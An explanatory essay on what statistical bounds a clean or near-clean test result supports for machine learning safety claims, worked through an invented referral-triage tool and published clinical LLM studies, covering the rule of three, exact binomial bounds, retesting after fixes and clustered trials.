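# How far safety claims can go when a machine learning system has been tested on a sample of inputs

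## From a test result to a safety claim

Safety testing of a machine learning system means running it on a sample of inputs, comparing its outputs with a trusted judgement, and drawing a conclusion about how it will behave in use. A machine learning system is software that gets its behaviour by fitting a model to examples, whereas ordinary software follows rules a programmer wrote. Hospitals have begun to use such systems to read scans, sort referrals and draft notes. A test covers a few hundred or a few thousand inputs, but the system receives new ones for as long as it is in service. If the claim is stated carefully enough, it is possible to say fairly exactly how much a good test result supports about those new inputs.

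Here, a failure is an output that breaks a stated safety requirement. The failure rate is the probability that one use of a stated kind ends in a failure. A trial is one independent test, counted in a stated unit such as a patient, a letter or a conversation. The reference standard is the judgement that testers score outputs against, such as the agreed view of a panel of clinicians.

The running example is a tool that reads incoming referral letters and flags the urgent ones. The tool and its numbers are invented. Its developers tested it on 1,000 letters, 60 of them urgent, and it flagged all 60. They want to write that the tool is safe.

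*Comparative Performance of Large Language Models in Ophthalmology Referral Triage* (Cardoso-Teixeira, Alves Ambrósio and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial systems built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, on 3,831 real Portuguese eye referrals. Each system sorted the referrals into 16 symptom categories, and the study compared its answers with the consensus of two ophthalmologists. Average accuracy was 68.7%, or 73.4% when the systems were given 957 labelled examples.

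### Why nobody can test every input

*A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023) gives the number of possible colour pictures at a small size, 256 by 256 pixels. Each pixel can take 16,777,216 colours, so the total is 16,777,216 raised to the power 65,536, a number with more than 470,000 digits. This overstates the problem, because nearly all of those pictures are noise that no camera would produce. But nobody can list the pictures a camera would produce, and there would still be far too many to test. Testing every possible input is no easier for free text, since a doctor can describe the same complaint in many different ways, mention it only in the last line, or misspell it.

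Ordinary software also has huge input spaces, so its testers sort inputs into groups that the program should treat alike and try a few from each. This mostly doesn't work for learned systems. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls such groups extremely difficult to define when the input is a set of pixels. The other standard method is coverage, which means testing until every part of the code has run. Almost any single image achieves that in a neural network (a model made of many simple connected units, or neurons), because the network puts every input through the same code. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, point out that a single test case can also satisfy a criterion that counts active neurons instead of lines of code. Testing therefore has no natural stopping point, a limitation that *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) lists next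 to the "oracle problem", the lack of a sure way to tell whether a given output is right.

Some very small systems can be tested completely. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test on simplified networks that advise pilots how to avoid a collision. The horizontal system consists of 40 networks, each of which takes only three numbers: the distance to the other aircraft, its bearing and its relative heading. Rounded to a grid, these make 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792 possible inputs per network. The vertical system has nine networks with 4,053,465 grid points each. The researchers ran each network at every point, compared its advice with an existing table of right answers, and stored the right answer wherever the network got it wrong. The network and its stored corrections are therefore correct together at every grid point, but the guarantee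 doesn't cover the positions between grid points, where real aircraft also fly. A letter-sorting tool can't be tested this way, because there is no finite list of letters and no table with the right answer for each.

### Why similar inputs are weak evidence

A learned system that handles one letter correctly may still mishandle a similar one, so one correct result is often a poor reason to skip testing similar letters. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its outputs fit the examples, but leaves its behaviour on other inputs largely undetermined. Rueß and Burton describe the behaviour of neural networks as uncertain even under small changes to the input, and cite attacks in which altering one pixel changes the answer.

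Rueß and Burton also define the property that the reply assumes. A network *f* is locally ε-resilient at an input *x* if *f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) for every input *x*′ with *d*(*x*, *x*′) < ε, where *d* measures the distance between inputs. A test at *x* gives only *f*(*x*), not the outputs for nearby inputs. A mathematical proof can sometimes determine whether the network is resilient at *x*, but the methods that Rueß and Burton review typically do not scale to networks with millions of neurons. For letters, it is also unclear what *d* should be.

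In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured a clinical version of the problem by having a language model rewrite patient cases, changing or removing the patient's gender, or making the tone more colourful or more anxious. Ten physicians and five models then answered three yes-or-no questions about each version: whether the patient could manage at home, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. On the original wording, GPT-4o agreed with the physician majority 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). On the colourful rewrites, its agreement fell by about ten percentage points.

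The rewrites may have changed the medical content as well as the wording, so the researchers repeated the analysis on only those cases where the physician majority gave the same answer to both versions. In these cases, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points on average. GPT-4o still lost 3.6 points and Qwen2.5-32B lost 13.0, while MedGemma-27B, the least accurate model at the start, lost only 1.3. The five models were old by the time the study appeared, so the sizes of the drops may well not carry over to newer systems. A machine also produced the rewrites, and an unchanged majority on a yes-or-no question does not prove that two messages are medically equivalent. Even so, good accuracy on one wording was a poor guide to accuracy on another in this study.

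Sometimes the same input gives different outputs. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* gave six chatbots the same 50 case descriptions three times. All three triage answers agreed in 78% to 96% of cases, depending on the chatbot. In the eye-referral study, the corresponding range was 59% to 80% before the systems saw labelled examples, but that study submitted all 3,831 referrals in a single prompt, which may explain some of the inconsistency.

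Systems also tend to be weakest where errors do the most harm. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), on car software, notes that even a representative training set may contain few safety-critical cases, because they are often rarer. The eye referrals fit this pattern. Several systems exceeded 90% accuracy on common categories such as diabetic screening, but all did poorly on acute visual loss, which is often an emergency.

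### Failure, hazard and harm

If the tool doesn't flag an urgent letter, that is a failure. It creates a hazard, a situation in which the failure can lead to harm, because the letter sits in the routine pile while the patient gets worse. Harm comes only if nobody steps in, and a clerk may notice the letter or the patient's doctor may telephone.

A rate of patient injury cannot be inferred from a rate of bad outputs. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, illustrate this with two studies from Kenya. In 16 primary-care clinics, reviewers found actively harmful advice from a language model in 115 of 1,469 patient encounters, and 67 of those recommendations reached the final notes. A later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in treatment failure after 14 days and reported no serious adverse events that its investigators judged to be related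 to the system. The trial does not show that the harmful advice was harmless, because a trial of that size can miss rare injuries and it is difficult to judge whether an adverse event is related to the system.

A tool can also be right about every patient and still do harm, for example by sending a clinic more referrals than it can handle, so that everyone waits longer. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give a subtler example, a system that recommends fluids and drugs for sepsis. Some fluid losses never enter the electronic record, so the system could recommend more fluid, reasonably given its data, for a patient who a clinician can see already has too much fluid. Whether that counts as a failure depends on what the safety requirement covers, and Habli and colleagues doubt that anyone can write down the full clinical intention in advance.

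Rueß and Burton put the relation into a formula, with different words. They call a component "faulty" when it breaks its specification, and keep "failure" for the whole system acting unsafely. If the component is the only thing that can go wrong, then

P(system unsafe) = P(system unsafe | component faulty) × P(component faulty).

Testing the letter tool by itself can provide evidence about only the last factor, because the other depends on the clerk, the telephone and everything else around the tool.

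### The seven parts of a bounded claim

A bounded claim is one that a test result could actually support. It has seven parts.

1. The failure meant. For the letter tool this is an urgent letter that the tool does not flag. "Error" is too vague: *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* scored accuracy and safety separately because an answer can get the medicine right and still advise the wrong timing of care.
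2. The unit of use. A letter, a patient and a week's post each have their own failure rate. The tool can miss only urgent letters, so the natural unit here is one urgent letter.
3. The population of inputs, meaning which clinics and patients, and in what proportions. How often each kind of input occurs in actual use is the operational profile. A system that copes well with diabetic screening and badly with acute visual loss will fail at one rate in a screening service and at another in an eye emergency department.
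4. The upper bound, which is the highest failure rate still compatible with the test result. Seeing no failures does not make this zero.
5. The confidence attached to the bound: how often, over many repeated tests, a bound worked out in the same way would lie at or above the true rate. The usual choice is 95%.
6. The system version, including the model, its instructions and its settings. One platform in the eye-referral study, Perplexity Pro, passed requests to various underlying models without letting the user see or fix which. A result for it attaches to no version that anyone could name.
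7. The conditions of use, such as who reads the letters that the tool does not flag, and how soon. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* holds that safety considerations mean something only within the wider clinical setting.

The full claim for the letter tool would be that version V, under conditions C, fails to flag at most a fraction *b* of the urgent letters in population P, with 95% confidence. A hospital manager who reads only that "the tool is safe" cannot tell which failures the testers looked for, in whose letters, with which release of the software, or how high the failure rate might still be.

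The list draws on AI red-teaming and safety engineering. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, proposes a reporting template for tests in which people try to provoke harmful output from a model. For each model separately, the template includes the category of harm, the trial unit, the exact counts, a 95% upper bound and the distance between test inputs and real ones. The conditions of use come from safety engineering, where an assurance case (a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe) is always made for a stated application and environment.

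### Three inferences behind every claim

Even a well-formed claim goes beyond its evidence, from tested cases to untested ones. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) calls this step a "leap of faith" and says the aim of safety assurance is to keep it as small as possible. The step consists of three inferences, and each needs its own support.

The test needs enough trials, because a tool that misses some urgent letters can by luck miss none in a short test. Trials also count in full only if they are independent. The 60 urgent letters in the invented test came from 12 clinics, five from each, and letters from one clinic may share a template or a doctor's habits of phrasing. If so, success on one letter makes success on the next more likely.

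The test inputs must represent the inputs the system receives in use. All the urgent letters in the test concerned adults, but a fifth of the urgent letters in use concern children. Kaur shows how bad such a mismatch can be in principle. Let Q be the distribution of test inputs and P the distribution of inputs in use, and suppose the system fails on every input in some region A and nowhere else. If inputs from Q almost never fall in A and inputs from P almost always do, the system can pass every test and still fail on almost every input in use. A test on Q with no failures therefore sets no limit on the failure rate under P without an assumption that links the two distributions. The tool may be excellent with letters about children, but we need evidence or argument from outside the test to conclude that it is.

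The scoring must also catch failures when they occur. The reviewer in the invented test catches nine in ten misses and marks the tenth as correct, so "missed none" means only that the reviewer found no misses. Kaur observes that the scoring rule determines what testers count, and therefore the rate they report, so a stricter judge will find more harm in the same outputs.

Kaur's list of conditions is slightly different. It has sample size, representativeness, and a requirement that good behaviour extend beyond the inputs tested. The rewording experiments are relevant to that last requirement, which can reasonably go under representing use because a system will receive reworded inputs in use. Scoring should be treated separately because a larger or better-chosen sample doesn't correct scoring errors. The same reviewer would still overlook one miss in ten if given ten times as many letters.

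## What a count of failures shows

A count of failures can supply the upper bound *b* on the letter tool's failure rate, which is one part of the tool's claim. The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that they resemble use, and that the reviewer catches every failure. The invented test does not fully meet any of these assumptions, so it could support no stronger bounds than those below.

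### The bound for zero failures

Suppose the true failure rate is *p*. One trial then passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean test becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.00. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. This is the rule of three, which James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand brought to doctors' attention in a 1983 paper called *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

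Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, restated the rule of three for surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended the rule for samples above 30, but it is close even at 20, where it gives an upper bound of 15% and the exact answer is 14%. They applied it to published series of appendix and gall-bladder operations, none of which had reported a major blood-vessel injury that killed a patient or led to the loss of a limb. The upper bounds ran from 4 in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100, so the smallest series couldn't rule out an unacceptable rate of these injuries even though it had reported none.

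The more familiar formula for a margin of error doesn't work when a test finds no failures. It adds and subtracts 1.96 × √(rate × (1 − rate)/n) from the observed rate, so when that rate is zero, the margin is also zero, however few trials there were. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that the common approximate methods can't handle zero events, and that clinical studies often give no interval in that case.

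### Matching the denominator to the claim

The letter tool missed no urgent letters in a test of 1,000 letters, but only 60 of those letters were urgent. The upper bound on the rate of misses is 0.30% among all letters (n = 1,000) and 4.9% among urgent letters (n = 60).

Both figures are correct. The 0.30% bounds the share of all incoming letters that are urgent and missed, and the 4.9% bounds the share of urgent letters that are missed. The developers' claim concerns urgent letters, so they need the 4.9% bound. The other 940 letters could show only how often the tool flags routine letters needlessly.

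In a service that receives 10,000 letters a year in the same mix, 600 will be urgent, and either bound allows for about 30 missed letters. A manager who reads 0.30% as the bound on the chance that an urgent letter goes unflagged will think that bound is sixteen times lower than it is. Developers can also lower the 0.30% figure without testing any more urgent letters. If they add 9,000 routine letters and the tool again misses nothing, they can report 0 of 10,000 and a bound of 0.03%.

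*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, on drug safety, notes that the rule of three can be used within age and gender groups, which means each group needs its own denominator. Each of the 12 clinics in the invented test supplied five urgent letters, so the bound for any one clinic is 45%. The test included no urgent letters about children, so it gives no bound for that group.

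### When some trials fail

The calculation extends to any number of failures. If x trials out of n fail, the upper bound is the rate at which x or fewer failures would have only a 5% chance:

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, summing over k = 0, 1, …, x.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. When x = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ is left, and the equation becomes the earlier one. This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. Statisticians call it exact because it comes from the binomial distribution itself, so it has at least the stated confidence at any sample size.

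If the letter tool had missed one of the 60 urgent letters, its bound would have been 7.7%, and two misses would have made it 10.1%. A tool that missed none of 20 urgent letters would have a higher bound, 13.9%. Two misses in 60 therefore support a stronger claim about the miss rate than a perfect score on 20.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues applied the method to a language model in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026). They gave the model the same prompt repeatedly and had a classifier label each answer harmful or harmless. They saw no harmful answers at a temperature of 0.7 and four at 1.0. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters the choice of words. Because every trial used the same prompt, each bound applies only to that prompt at that temperature. When there are no failures, the interval for the failure rate starts at zero, so the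 data are consistent with both a system that never fails and one that fails at the upper bound.

Nazeri and colleagues use two-sided intervals, whereas the equations above give one-sided bounds. A one-sided 95% upper bound allows a 5% chance of falling below the true rate. A two-sided 95% interval splits that 5% between its two ends, so its upper end allows only a 2.5% chance and is therefore higher. With zero failures, the upper end is 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The letter tool's upper bound rises from 4.9% to 6.0%.

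A safety claim usually needs only the upper end of the interval, so a one-sided bound is the natural choice, but a report has to state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided. Zhu and Chang (2026), in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, tested a fault-detection procedure in a simulator and obtained two separate results of 0 out of 20. They give upper limits of 13.9% and 16.8%, which differ because the first is one-sided and the second two-sided, and they label both. *Early clinical experience with a novel automated fecal management system*, a study of a device for hospital patients, reports 3/n as the upper end of a two-sided 95% interval, but 3/n is about a fifth too low for that.

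### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that at least 95% of bounds calculated this way lie at or above the true rate. The probability that the letter tool misses fewer than 4.9% of urgent letters may not be 95%, because it also depends on how common bad tools were to begin with.

Suppose a hospital tests 100 tools, each on 60 urgent letters. Ninety of the tools are bad and miss 5% of urgent letters, while the other 10 miss none. A bad tool passes without a miss with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so about four bad tools pass, along with all 10 good ones. The test catches more than 95% of the bad tools, but a hospital that picks at random from the roughly 14 that passed has about a 29% chance of picking a bad one.

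Stating the probability that a system is safe requires a prior distribution, which expresses what was believed about the failure rate before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how much the prior matters when the count is zero. Its example, taken from the 1983 paper, is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% on the reaction rate. The old agent caused a reaction in 0.15% of patients. Someone who expects the new agent to be about as risky, and is 95% sure beforehand that its rate is below 0.75%, should be 95% sure after the 167 patients that the rate is below 0.11%.

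Claiming to know nothing beforehand doesn't remove the difficulty. Statisticians have several standard priors for expressing ignorance, and Winkler and colleagues found that the 95% limit for the same 167 patients ranged from close to zero to 1.8%, depending on which one was used. They conclude that analysts should state what they believe and report the whole resulting distribution. This seems only partly right for a safety claim that has to convince sceptics, since a sceptical buyer won't share the developer's prior. Both sides can, however, calculate the confidence bound without agreeing on a prior.

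Their other warning, which is harder to dispute, is that an upper bound that is cautious for one purpose can be unsafe to use in another calculation. One author's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate gives about a 2% chance that she had the disorder, while using their best estimate of that rate gives about 5%, so the "conservative" figure made the disorder look less likely. Similarly, 4.9% is an upper bound on the letter tool's miss rate, and a planner should not use it to forecast how many letters the tool will miss.

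### How often an unsafe system passes

The expression (1 − p)ⁿ also gives the chance that a system with a known failure rate p passes n trials without a failure. When p is unacceptably high, this is the probability of wrongly certifying the system. A tool that misses one urgent letter in 50 has a 30% chance of catching every one in a test of 60 urgent letters.

The second column of the table gives the number of trials without a failure needed to bring the 95% bound below each rate. The last two columns give the chance that a system with that rate passes a test the size of the letter tool's and a test of 520 trials, respectively.

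| True failure rate | Clean trials needed to rule it out | Chance of a clean run of 60 | Chance of a clean run of 520 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 4.6% | practically 0 |
| 1% | 299 | 55% | 0.5% |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 94% | 59% |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 99.4% | 95% |

Kaur applied this arithmetic to red-team tests, using the example of AdvBench, a widely used public collection of 520 prompts that ask for harmful output. If a model produces nothing harmful on any of them, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%, or about one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59% chance of passing all 520.

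For the letter tool, getting the bound below 1% would take 299 urgent letters in a row without a miss. If six in every hundred letters are urgent, the developers would have to collect about 5,000 letters, unless they picked urgent ones from an archive. Showing that the failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials, and some rates are too low for any practical test to show.

It would be easy to conclude that clean results are worth very little. Kaur argues that this goes too far. She compares two hypotheses, that the failure rate is some worrying value p and that it is half of that, and asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between them. The odds on the higher rate are multiplied by

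[(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ.

With 520 prompts and p = 1%, this is about 1/14, so a clean result is strong evidence for the lower rate, moving the odds towards it by a factor of 14. The factor is only 1.3 with p = 0.1% and 1.03 with p = 0.01%, so the same result is almost no evidence about rare failures.

A tester can work out the boundary between the two before running the test. A clean run of n trials shifts the odds by at least a factor F only if p is above roughly 2 ln(F)/n. For a tenfold shift, that is about 0.9% with 520 prompts and about 7% with 60 urgent letters, so a clean result in the invented test is good evidence only against a high miss rate. The boundary also depends on F and on choosing half the rate as the alternative. Kaur derives F from the stakes. If deploying an unsafe system would be 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the two hypotheses start out equally likely, F should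 be 100. Reaching that factor takes 915 clean trials at a rate of 1% and 9,204 at 0.1%.

At a rate of 1%, she says, a clean run of 520 carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one failure. This headline comparison is easy to misread because both results point towards safety. The two hypotheses predict about five failures and about two or three, so even a run with one failure favours the lower rate. She acknowledges this when she works out the rate above which it happens. A single failure that testers can reproduce also establishes that the system can fail in that way, which no clean run can do.

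She also separates bounding one model's failure rate from showing that a new model is better than an old one. If an update truly cuts the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%, a test needs about 3,679 prompts for each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Ruling out a 1% failure rate for a single model takes 299 trials with no failures. A developer who says that an update "halved the failure rate" therefore needs far more testing than one who says that the rate is below 1%.

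Kaur's paper is a single-author preprint from APIsec Research Labs, a security company's laboratory. Its origin matters less than usual for the numbers here, because they follow from (1 − p)ⁿ and the odds formula, and recomputing them gives the same values. She claims no new mathematics. Her verdicts on particular test suites, however, depend on the failure rates she assumes for real models, and she notes that published estimates of those rates are sparse. The 520 prompts may also amount to fewer than 520 independent trials if many share a template.

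### No hallucinations in 135 letters

*AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (Awan and Raza, 2026) reports no hallucinations in 135 letters written by three language models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the United States, a doctor often has to send a patient's insurer a letter like this to get permission before starting a treatment. The models wrote the letters for invented patients in five medical specialties. Awan and Raza counted as hallucinations any drugs, test values, trial citations, diagnosis codes or insurer policies that the model had made up.

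Zero failures in 135 letters gives an upper bound of 2.2% on the failure rate. But the letters covered only 45 patients, with three models each writing one letter per patient. A clinic would use one of these models, and each had 0 failures in 45 letters, which gives a bound of 6.4%. The pooled bound of 2.2% would apply to a clinic that picked a model at random for every letter. It also assumes that the three letters about each patient are independent, although a case that leads one model to invent something may well lead the others to do the same. Within one specialty, each model wrote nine letters, so the bound for a single model is 28%.

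How closely anyone checked the letters matters even more. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers who see a count of zero to ask how thorough the detection methods were, as well as how many patients took part and for how long. Awan and Raza selected five letters to review by hand, comparing every drug, dose, clinical value and trial citation with the patient's details. Finding no failures in five letters gives an upper bound of 45% on the failure rate. Only one of the five was Gemini's, and a single clean letter gives a bound of 95%. The paper doesn't explain how anyone checked the other 130, but it mentions a false alarm in which "citalopram" was found inside the longer drug name "escitalopram", which suggests an automatic text search. Such a search might be good at finding invented drug names but bad at finding invented clinical details. The evidence is therefore equivalent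 to a careful check of somewhere between 5 and 135 letters, and the paper doesn't give enough detail to narrow that range.

Awan and Raza supplied all the relevant clinical facts in their prompts, and they expect more fabrication when a model has to work from incomplete records. The zero also applies only to the kind of error they counted. None of GPT-4o's 45 letters included a billing code, which many insurers need to process a request. A clinic that read only "zero hallucinations" might not know to add one before sending the letters. By the same arithmetic, 45 omissions in 45 letters put the omission rate at 93.6% or higher, with 95% confidence.

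### Fixing a failure and testing again

Testing usually finds failures, which developers then fix. Suppose the letter tool's first run had missed one of the 60 urgent letters. The developers adjust the tool and run it on the same 60 letters again, and this time it flags them all. They would like to report 0 misses in 60 and an upper bound of 4.9% on the miss rate.

The bound doesn't hold, because it relied on a bad tool having only a small chance, (1 − p)ⁿ, of a clean result. If the developers keep adjusting the tool until it passes these 60 letters, it is certain to pass eventually, even if it only memorises them. Good and bad tools would both pass, so a clean result provides very little evidence about letters that nobody has tried. The rerun is still worth doing, since it shows that the fix works on the letter that exposed the problem and hasn't broken the other 59.

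In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) consider a reliability claim of the kind engineers make for some nuclear systems, based on random tests drawn from the operational profile. The test report says that the system "passed N tests". Almost any system will eventually pass N tests if failures along the way are ignored, so they replace the phrase with "N successive failure-free demands and no other failures". This wording prevents a team from adding together passes from before and after a failure, or from testing repeatedly and reporting only a run without failures.

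Fresh letters don't fully solve the second problem. If a tool misses 5% of urgent letters and none of the developers' fixes help, it still has a 4.6% chance of getting through a test on 60 new urgent letters with no misses. If the developers allow up to five attempts, each with new letters, the chance of at least one pass is 21%. They can correct for this by planning the attempts in advance and making each test harder. With 90 urgent letters per attempt, the chance of a false pass across all five falls back to about 5%. They can also decide in advance to tolerate a miss. A bound below 5% takes 59 letters with no misses, 93 with one, or 124 with two, provided that they choose the number of letters beforehand and don't keep adding more until the result looks right.

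A fix also produces a new version of the system, and tests passed by the old version count only for that version. One of Bloomfield and Rushby's conditions for a sound test is that the software tested is the software that will run. They are similarly doubtful about evidence from a predecessor. In one of their examples, engineers had validated the procedure for judging test results against an earlier version of the system, and the requirements had since changed slightly. The old validation does not cover the parts that changed, unless someone can show how those parts relate to the rest.

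The bound on the old version's miss rate can sometimes still apply after a fix. Suppose the developers fix the missed letter only by adding a rule that flags any letter containing a certain phrase. The new version then flags every letter that the old one flagged, plus a few more. Its miss rate can't be higher than before, so the old version's bound of 7.7%, from one miss in 60, still applies. This argument doesn't work if they retrain the model instead, because retraining can change the tool's behaviour on any letter, including the 59 it handled correctly. A bound below 7.7% for the retrained version has to come from letters that played no part in the fix.

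In practice this means keeping one set of letters for development and another for testing. Zhu and Chang chose their detection threshold on development data, fixed it, and then ran the formal test on separately generated cases. The letter tool's developers could do the same, but once someone uses a held-out letter to decide on a change, it becomes part of the development set. At the clinics' usual mix, the developers would then need about 1,000 new letters to find another 60 urgent ones.

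## What counts as one test, and who scores it

The letter tool's bound of 4.9% still has to be raised to account for letters that are not independent and for misses the reviewer overlooks.

### Trials that come in clusters

Two trials are independent if knowing the result of one doesn't help predict the result of the other. Letters that share a clinic's template are not independent. Sentences in one note share a patient and a single run of the model, and several notes on one consultation share everything the patient said. Repeated answers to one prompt have even more in common, since they differ only by chance. Kaur extends the point to deliberate attacks on a model, counting an expert's hundred probes as one trial if the expert chose each probe based on the last answer.

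The standard measure of what clustering costs is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r.

Here m is the number of trials in each cluster and r is the correlation between results within a cluster. If r = 0, the trials are independent, and if r = 1, each cluster passes or fails as a whole. The effective sample size is the number of trials divided by the design effect. With 25 prompts per cluster and r of only 0.1, Kaur gets a design effect of 3.4, so the effective sample size is about 29% of the number of trials.

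For the letter tool, m is 5. If r is 0.2, the design effect is 1.8, and the 60 letters are worth about 33.3 independent ones. Kaur advises against putting 33.3 into the exact bound, which would give 8.6%, because that bound needs a whole number of independent trials. Also, the design effect describes how much clustering widens the spread of an observed failure rate, whereas a zero-failure bound depends on how often a test finds no failures.

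The beta-binomial model answers that second question directly. It gives each clinic its own miss rate, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1) whose mean is the overall rate p. Within a clinic, letters are independent at that clinic's rate. The chance that one clinic's m letters all pass is

∏ [1 − pc/(c + i)], multiplying over i = 0, 1, …, m − 1, where c = (1 − r)/r.

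Raising this to the 12th power, for the 12 clinics, and setting the result equal to 0.05 gives p = 6.9%. This beta-binomial bound is higher than the 4.9% for independent letters but lower than the shortcut's bound, which overcorrected.

The bound depends heavily on r, which can't be estimated from a test without a failure. Every letter had the same result, so there is no variation within or between clinics from which to calculate it. The value has to come from earlier tests or from a cautious guess. The bound is 10.6% with r = 0.5 and 22% with r = 1, when the test amounts to 12 trials.

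Clustering also means that extra letters lower the bound more when they come from new clinics. If the developers tested ten times as many urgent letters, 600 in all, from the same 12 clinics and the tool missed none, the bound at r = 0.2 would fall to 2.3%. If the 600 letters came from 120 clinics instead, five from each, and the tool again missed none, it would fall to 0.7%.

Published tests can be much more tightly clustered than this. *Ethical implications of using general-purpose LLMs in clinical settings* (Esmaeilzadeh, 2025) tested three models with six styles of prompt on five clinical scenarios, and reports critical safety issues in 12.2% of the 90 responses. The rate ran from 2.3% on the simplest scenario to 23.1% on the hardest, so the average depends heavily on which five scenarios the study used. For a claim about new patients, the sample size is closer to five than to 90. The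 unit being scored is also unclear, because each scenario had 18 responses and one in 18 is already 5.6%. The 2.3% must therefore be a share of something else, perhaps individual clinicians' ratings.

### 12,999 sentences, 450 notes, 25 consultations

The choice of unit matters most in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025). Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues describe their study as, to their knowledge, the largest manual evaluation of clinical notes written by a language model. They ran 18 experiments with GPT-4, each using a different configuration of prompts and processing steps to produce 25 notes from 25 consultation transcripts. Most of the transcripts came from PriMock, a public set of mock primary-care consultations between real clinicians and actors.

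The study recruited 50 doctors as reviewers. Two of them checked every sentence of each note against the transcript and marked unsupported sentences as hallucinations. They also checked every sentence of the transcript against the note to find clinically relevant omissions. An error was "major" if leaving it uncorrected could change the patient's diagnosis or management. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

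Of the 12,999 note sentences, 191 were hallucinations (1.47%), and 84 of those were major. Of the 49,590 transcript sentences, the notes omitted 1,712 (3.45%), including 286 major omissions.

Doctors, though, sign whole notes rather than single sentences. Notes averaged about 29 sentences, so there were roughly two hallucinated sentences for every five notes and one major hallucination for every five or six. At most 18.7% of the notes contained a major hallucination. The share was lower if some notes contained more than one, which the totals don't show. There were also 3.8 omissions per note on average, including about two major ones for every three notes.

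Each consultation had almost eight hallucinated sentences and more than three major ones, spread over 18 versions of the note. The figure of 18 is approximate because the final experiment used a different public collection, ACI-Bench. But each new configuration ran on the same transcripts as the baseline it was compared with, so the number of independent consultations is far below 450. With 520 sentences per consultation, even an r of 0.01 gives a design effect of about 6, which makes the 12,999 sentences equivalent to roughly 2,100 independent ones.

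The pooled rate doesn't describe any system that a clinic would use, either. One experiment had clinicians write the notes, and another gave the model deliberately flawed notes to repair. In a third, the model extracted a list of facts before writing, and that configuration produced 25 of the 84 major hallucinations. A buyer needs the rate for a single configuration, and that rate is based on 25 notes.

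Asgari and colleagues report that a better prompt cut major hallucinations by 75%, from four to one. With one failing note in 25, the upper bound on the share of notes with a major hallucination is still 17.6%, even if the 25 consultations were independent and the reviewers caught everything. The improvement is also uncertain, because if both prompts were equally likely to produce each of the five hallucinations, the new one would do at least this well 19% of the time by chance. The fall in major omissions, from 24 to 10, is better evidence. A split that favourable would occur by chance only about 1% of the time if omissions were independent, but omissions from the same note probably aren't.

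Another series of changes "eliminated" major omissions, from 61 to none in 25 notes. With none in 25, the 95% upper bound on the share of notes with a major omission is 11.3%. On the study's risk scale, an error's likelihood is "very low" below 1% and "low" up to 10%, so 25 notes without a major omission can't establish even "low" with 95% confidence. Both of the best configurations also came from repeated adjustment on a small set of consultations, so they still need a test on fresh transcripts.

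The paper's most striking claim is that refined prompts brought major errors below the rate in human note-taking. It takes the human rate from a published average of one error and four omissions per note. The best-known configuration, Experiment 8, had one major hallucination and 10 major omissions in 25 notes, or 0.04 and 0.4 per note. But the human averages also include minor errors. Adding back the 74 minor omissions brings the configuration to 3.4 omissions per note against the human 4, a much smaller advantage. Different reviewers also did the two counts. The paper gives no human rate for major hallucinations to compare with the 17.6%. The closest to a fair comparison is the experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes and the same process scored them. Their notes had slightly more hallucinations and fewer omissions.

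Asgari and colleagues acknowledge that they used a small sample of transcripts so that they could annotate many configurations. They also list relying on one model and on direct prompting as limitations. All of them worked for Tortus AI, which develops this kind of software, when they wrote the paper. Still, the study used two doctors per note and a full check of the transcript, which is more scrutiny than most such tests get, and its data are good for identifying clearly bad prompts.

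### One answer per case

Asgari and colleagues set GPT-4's temperature to zero and fixed its random seed to make the notes as repeatable as possible. Many systems in use give different answers to the same input, and a test with one answer per case can't show how much those answers vary.

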